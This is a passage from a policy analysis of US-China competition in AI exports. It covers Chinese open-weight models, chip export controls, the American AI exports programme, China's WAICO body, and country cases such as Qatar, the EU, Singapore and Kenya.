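The export controls on Fable showed that the American government can cut foreigners off from a closed model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the developers of open models cannot control who has them. China therefore cannot cut off people who have already downloaded a Chinese model's weights.

China may still benefit, because open weights make an American cutoff less damaging. A company that keeps Kimi on its own machines as a fallback has much less to fear from a US order cutting off its access to American models, even though Moonshot has no control over the company. The Chinese government might value weaker American leverage more than the licence fees.

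IFP, an American think tank, argues in *America's AI Exports Program* that the United States should favour cloud services over hardware sales in countries that are not close allies. It says a cloud company can check who its customers are, keep records and withdraw access, which is harder for a seller of chips, who loses track of them once they cross the border. Cloud services also bring in money every month.

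### Content, standards and hardware

The AI researcher Andrew Ng compares the influence of widely used models to that of Hollywood films. In Noema's *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, he says, for example, that a model asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989 will answer according to the values of the country it comes from. Tests of Chinese models partly support him, but the slant was much weaker in English than in Chinese, and a host can remove some of it with further training.

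It is less clear that Chinese models spread Chinese technical standards. Moonshot's API accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Developers usually download the weights of its Kimi models from Hugging Face, an American company, and many run them on Nvidia chips, so they can adopt a Chinese model and still use American technology for nearly everything else. Luong gives a better example of Chinese influence in DeepSeek's R1, which helped popularise very large sparse models and step-by-step reasoning. Both are now standard in frontier models.

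Influence of this kind lasts only if switching is difficult. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that once a country has built hospitals or power grids on a supplier's AI, it can hardly reverse that choice. This may be true of a hospital's whole computer system, but a model alone is usually easier to replace, as DoorDash's answers to Congress suggest.

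The United States gains from the use of Chinese models through hardware. A company that rents an Nvidia chip to run Alibaba's Qwen pays for the chip but pays Alibaba nothing. According to IFP, American companies accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States in 2025, and operated more than a quarter of them. Kyle Chan reports that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent are expanding their AI cloud services abroad, especially in emerging markets. Alibaba has the clearest reason to give models away, since a developer who likes Qwen may later pay to run it on Alibaba's cloud.

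### Do open models and factories reinforce each other?

Luong's paper for the US-China Commission makes the most ambitious case that openness benefits China. It describes two feedback loops. In the first, people adopt and modify open models, and Chinese developers build on the results. In the second, Chinese factories and robots use AI, and the data they produce help improve later models. Small models connect the two loops, because a factory can cheaply adapt one to inspect parts or plan deliveries. American chip controls limit the training of the largest models but hardly affect small ones that run on ordinary hardware.

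However, the second loop does not need foreign users. A factory in Vietnam that runs Qwen on its own machines sends Alibaba no production data. Data do not move easily inside China either. Luong acknowledges this by quoting Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, who called the country's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered". In one of Luong's examples, cameras in a Guangdong factory reduced equipment repairs by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year, but the example does not show that the factory's data improved anyone else's model. The paper makes a good case that open models help Chinese industry, but its evidence that foreign adoption adds to this is much weaker.

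Luong also accepts that American products lead in the applications where most of the money is. In December 2025 GitHub's coding assistant had 304 million visits, while Comate, Baidu's equivalent, had fewer than two million. Luong suggests that businesses may prefer American models for political and security reasons even when Chinese ones are nearly as good and much cheaper.

### Soft power and the Chinese government's case

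Soft power is the ability to influence others by attraction rather than by threats or payment. Daniels and Dohmen (2026) argue in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that open models have become an important part of soft power for both the United States and China. To counter the influence China hopes to gain, they want the United States to support open models more strongly, adjust its export controls and encourage companies to use permissive licences.

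Using a Chinese model is unlikely to improve people's opinion of China if they do not know they are using one, as was the case for Cursor's first Composer 2 users. A gain in reputation is more plausible among developers, who know where a model comes from. Chinese models were already spreading in 2025, when Pew's survey found little trust in China to regulate AI. Researchers could look for an effect on public opinion by comparing how views of China change in countries where its models spread quickly with how they change where the models spread slowly.

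The Chinese government presents open models as help for countries that cannot afford to train their own. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, told a United Nations meeting in July 2026 that China would help the Global South build AI technologies and services, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI models gain global users* (2026). bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called open-source AI a "rare historic opportunity" later that month.

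A university in Ghana can download Qwen, adapt it to a local language and keep it, without paying Alibaba or asking Beijing for permission. But this is true only of models whose weights developers have already released. The draft export controls of October could let the Chinese government withhold the strongest future models, so a country that plans around open Chinese releases still depends on decisions made in China.

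### Should the United States subsidise open models?

Kyle Chan argues that American companies concentrate on the most capable models, while Chinese policymakers care more about efficiency, wide adoption and uses in the physical world. Chan thinks the shortage of strong American open models leaves an important channel of influence to China, and that the US government might offer American developers incentives to produce more of them.

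An American open model would have the same drawbacks for the United States as Qwen has for China. A good free model might also take more customers from Claude and GPT than from Qwen. The better argument for a subsidy is that it would give buyers who want to run a model themselves an alternative to Chinese weights. That would reduce China's influence even if it brought the United States little money.

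### Computing power and revenue

Others think model use matters less than who has the chips and the money. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the American strategy as a bet that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and calls hardware the clearest American lead. On this view, a popular model is easy to replace, but a country with far more computing power can train the next one and serve more paying customers.

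The main objection is that the lead may not last, partly because of the export controls meant to protect it. Kyle Chan argues that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term but pushed China to develop its own chips. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had nearly 41%. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. These chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, and Chinese factories struggle to make enough advanced chips, so the United States will probably keep a large advantage abroad for at least a few years.

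China's gains in open models may be easy to reverse. Llama lost most of its share of new derivative models in eighteen months, and developers could leave Qwen just as quickly. JPMorganChase, by contrast, concludes that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse.

### What the two governments offer abroad

The United States promotes its AI through a programme that President Trump ordered in July 2025. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package, from chips and data processing to models, security and applications. According to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, the rules in principle require at least 51% of the hardware's value to be American and the models to come from American-controlled companies. They bar Chinese open-weight models from every package. They allow a foreign company to be the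 lead supplier of hardware or models only by special exemption, and only in its own country.

The programme started slowly. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described delays and confusion in March. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Officials said this was more than they expected, but former officials told Politico that the number was far lower than expected.

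*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department chose 33 groups on 16 November. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's new name for AI.) *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (Free Press Journal, 2026) counts 19 companies leading them. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments, and successful sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for government loans. Since 30 November companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering a complete package.

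The programme may mostly reward sales that would have happened anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the government to use it for strategic aims instead. The funding available is also limited. IFP estimates that the two government lenders likely to support the programme have about $305 billion for the next six years. That is $51 billion a year for projects of every kind, or 8% of what the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend in 2026. The money could make the most difference in places those companies would otherwise neglect, and IFP recommends concentrating on countries such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia.

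China has no exact equivalent. On 16 July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports 29 founding members and eight that joined soon afterwards. On 17 July China published an action plan for international cooperation on AI, which covers data, access to computing power and open-source development, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Chinese companies do much of the practical promotion. For example, Huawei helped get DeepSeek into African phone operators' services.

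| Offer | What it promises | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| American exports programme | Government help for 33 packages | Sellers chosen |
| American deal with Qatar | Permission to export up to 300,000 chips by the end of 2028 | Agreed on 23 November 2026 |
| Microsoft and G42 data centre in Kenya | One gigawatt of capacity | Stalled |
| Chinese action plan | Data, computing power and open-source AI | Published |
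| WAICO | Cooperation on AI and its governance | 37 members; leadership undecided in August |

None of these announcements shows that anyone is using more American or Chinese AI as a result. No publicly documented Chinese deal abroad appears to involve nearly as many chips as Qatar's. Huawei would struggle to supply a deal that large, since 300,000 chips is 40% of the Ascend 950PRs it expected to make in 2026, and it has many customers at home.

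Winning foreign users may also matter less than both governments assume. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States should prepare for a long contest over how widely its economy uses AI rather than a sprint to build the first human-level system. If that is right, countries that don't develop frontier models can still gain a lot by using other countries' models well.

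### Qatar

Qatar has chosen American hardware. Under the agreement described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 chips may go to QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 to American-operated data centres in Qatar. The department puts the value at tens of billions of dollars. Qatar already has close economic and security ties with the United States, and probably could not buy as much computing power anywhere else.

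The United States would earn money from the sale of all 300,000 chips in the deal, but only the 200,000 in American-run data centres would also bring in cloud revenue and let an American company cut off a customer. QAI would control the other 100,000, subject to American rules on security and customer vetting.

The announcement does not mention which models Qatar may run. IFP warns that selling only hardware allows Chinese companies to put their own software on American chips. Unless unpublished terms forbid it, QAI could offer Qwen to its customers alongside American models. Qatar's alignment with the United States on chips therefore does not necessarily require it to give up Chinese models.

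### The European Union

The European Union is trying to build up its own suppliers but still depends on American ones. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains. According to GPPi, supporting European developers would give the EU more independence but would require more investment and, for now, mean using weaker models. Buying the best American or Chinese technology would avoid those drawbacks but leave Europe more exposed to pressure.

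The American exports programme offers Europe a limited role. Mistral could lead on models in a package for France if it worked with American companies on the hardware, but not in a package for Kenya. This arrangement would help Mistral at home without making it a rival to American developers elsewhere.

Other European companies may have more to gain. Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens have shown interest in the programme because they make equipment or software that could go into American packages. Siemens is also experimenting with Chinese models, which it could not include in an American package. A European company that joins may therefore need to keep its work for the programme separate from its other AI work.

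### Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil

SEA-LION, Singapore's national project for Southeast Asian languages, moved to Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as its base. Alibaba gains prestige and perhaps cloud customers, but no control over the weights Singapore already has.

Indonesia and Brazil have not committed to either American or Chinese AI. Both were founding members of WAICO, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026), but membership does not require them to use Chinese models, and ChatGPT is the leading chatbot in Brazil. IFP calls them "swing states" that have good reason to deal with both the United States and China, because they want American technology without depending on it.

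All three countries need American permission for advanced chips under the rule of November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get a licence. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) exempts chips for companies headquartered in the United States from the new requirement, as long as those companies meet reporting conditions.

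The new licence requirement favours American cloud companies, which can get chips without it. If a bank in Jakarta cannot get its own chips and runs Qwen on an American cloud instead, the United States gets the revenue, the chip sale and the power to cut the bank off, even though the model is Chinese.

### Kenya and other African countries

Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, one of Africa's most ambitious AI projects, but it has reportedly stalled. Data centres in the United States are only now reaching that scale. IFP cites the project as a case of building more than local customers need, and recommends smaller projects for countries in a similar position. IFP thinks China could compete in such markets by combining a modest number of chips with other equipment.

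Ten of WAICO's founding members are African, including Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Like Indonesia and Brazil, these governments can belong to a Chinese-led organisation and still buy American services.

Ng believes that African countries have adopted Chinese models far more widely than American ones. Microsoft's estimates do not support this for chatbots, since they suggest that a substantial minority of users in Africa use DeepSeek. Ng may have meant open models, which he was discussing at the time.
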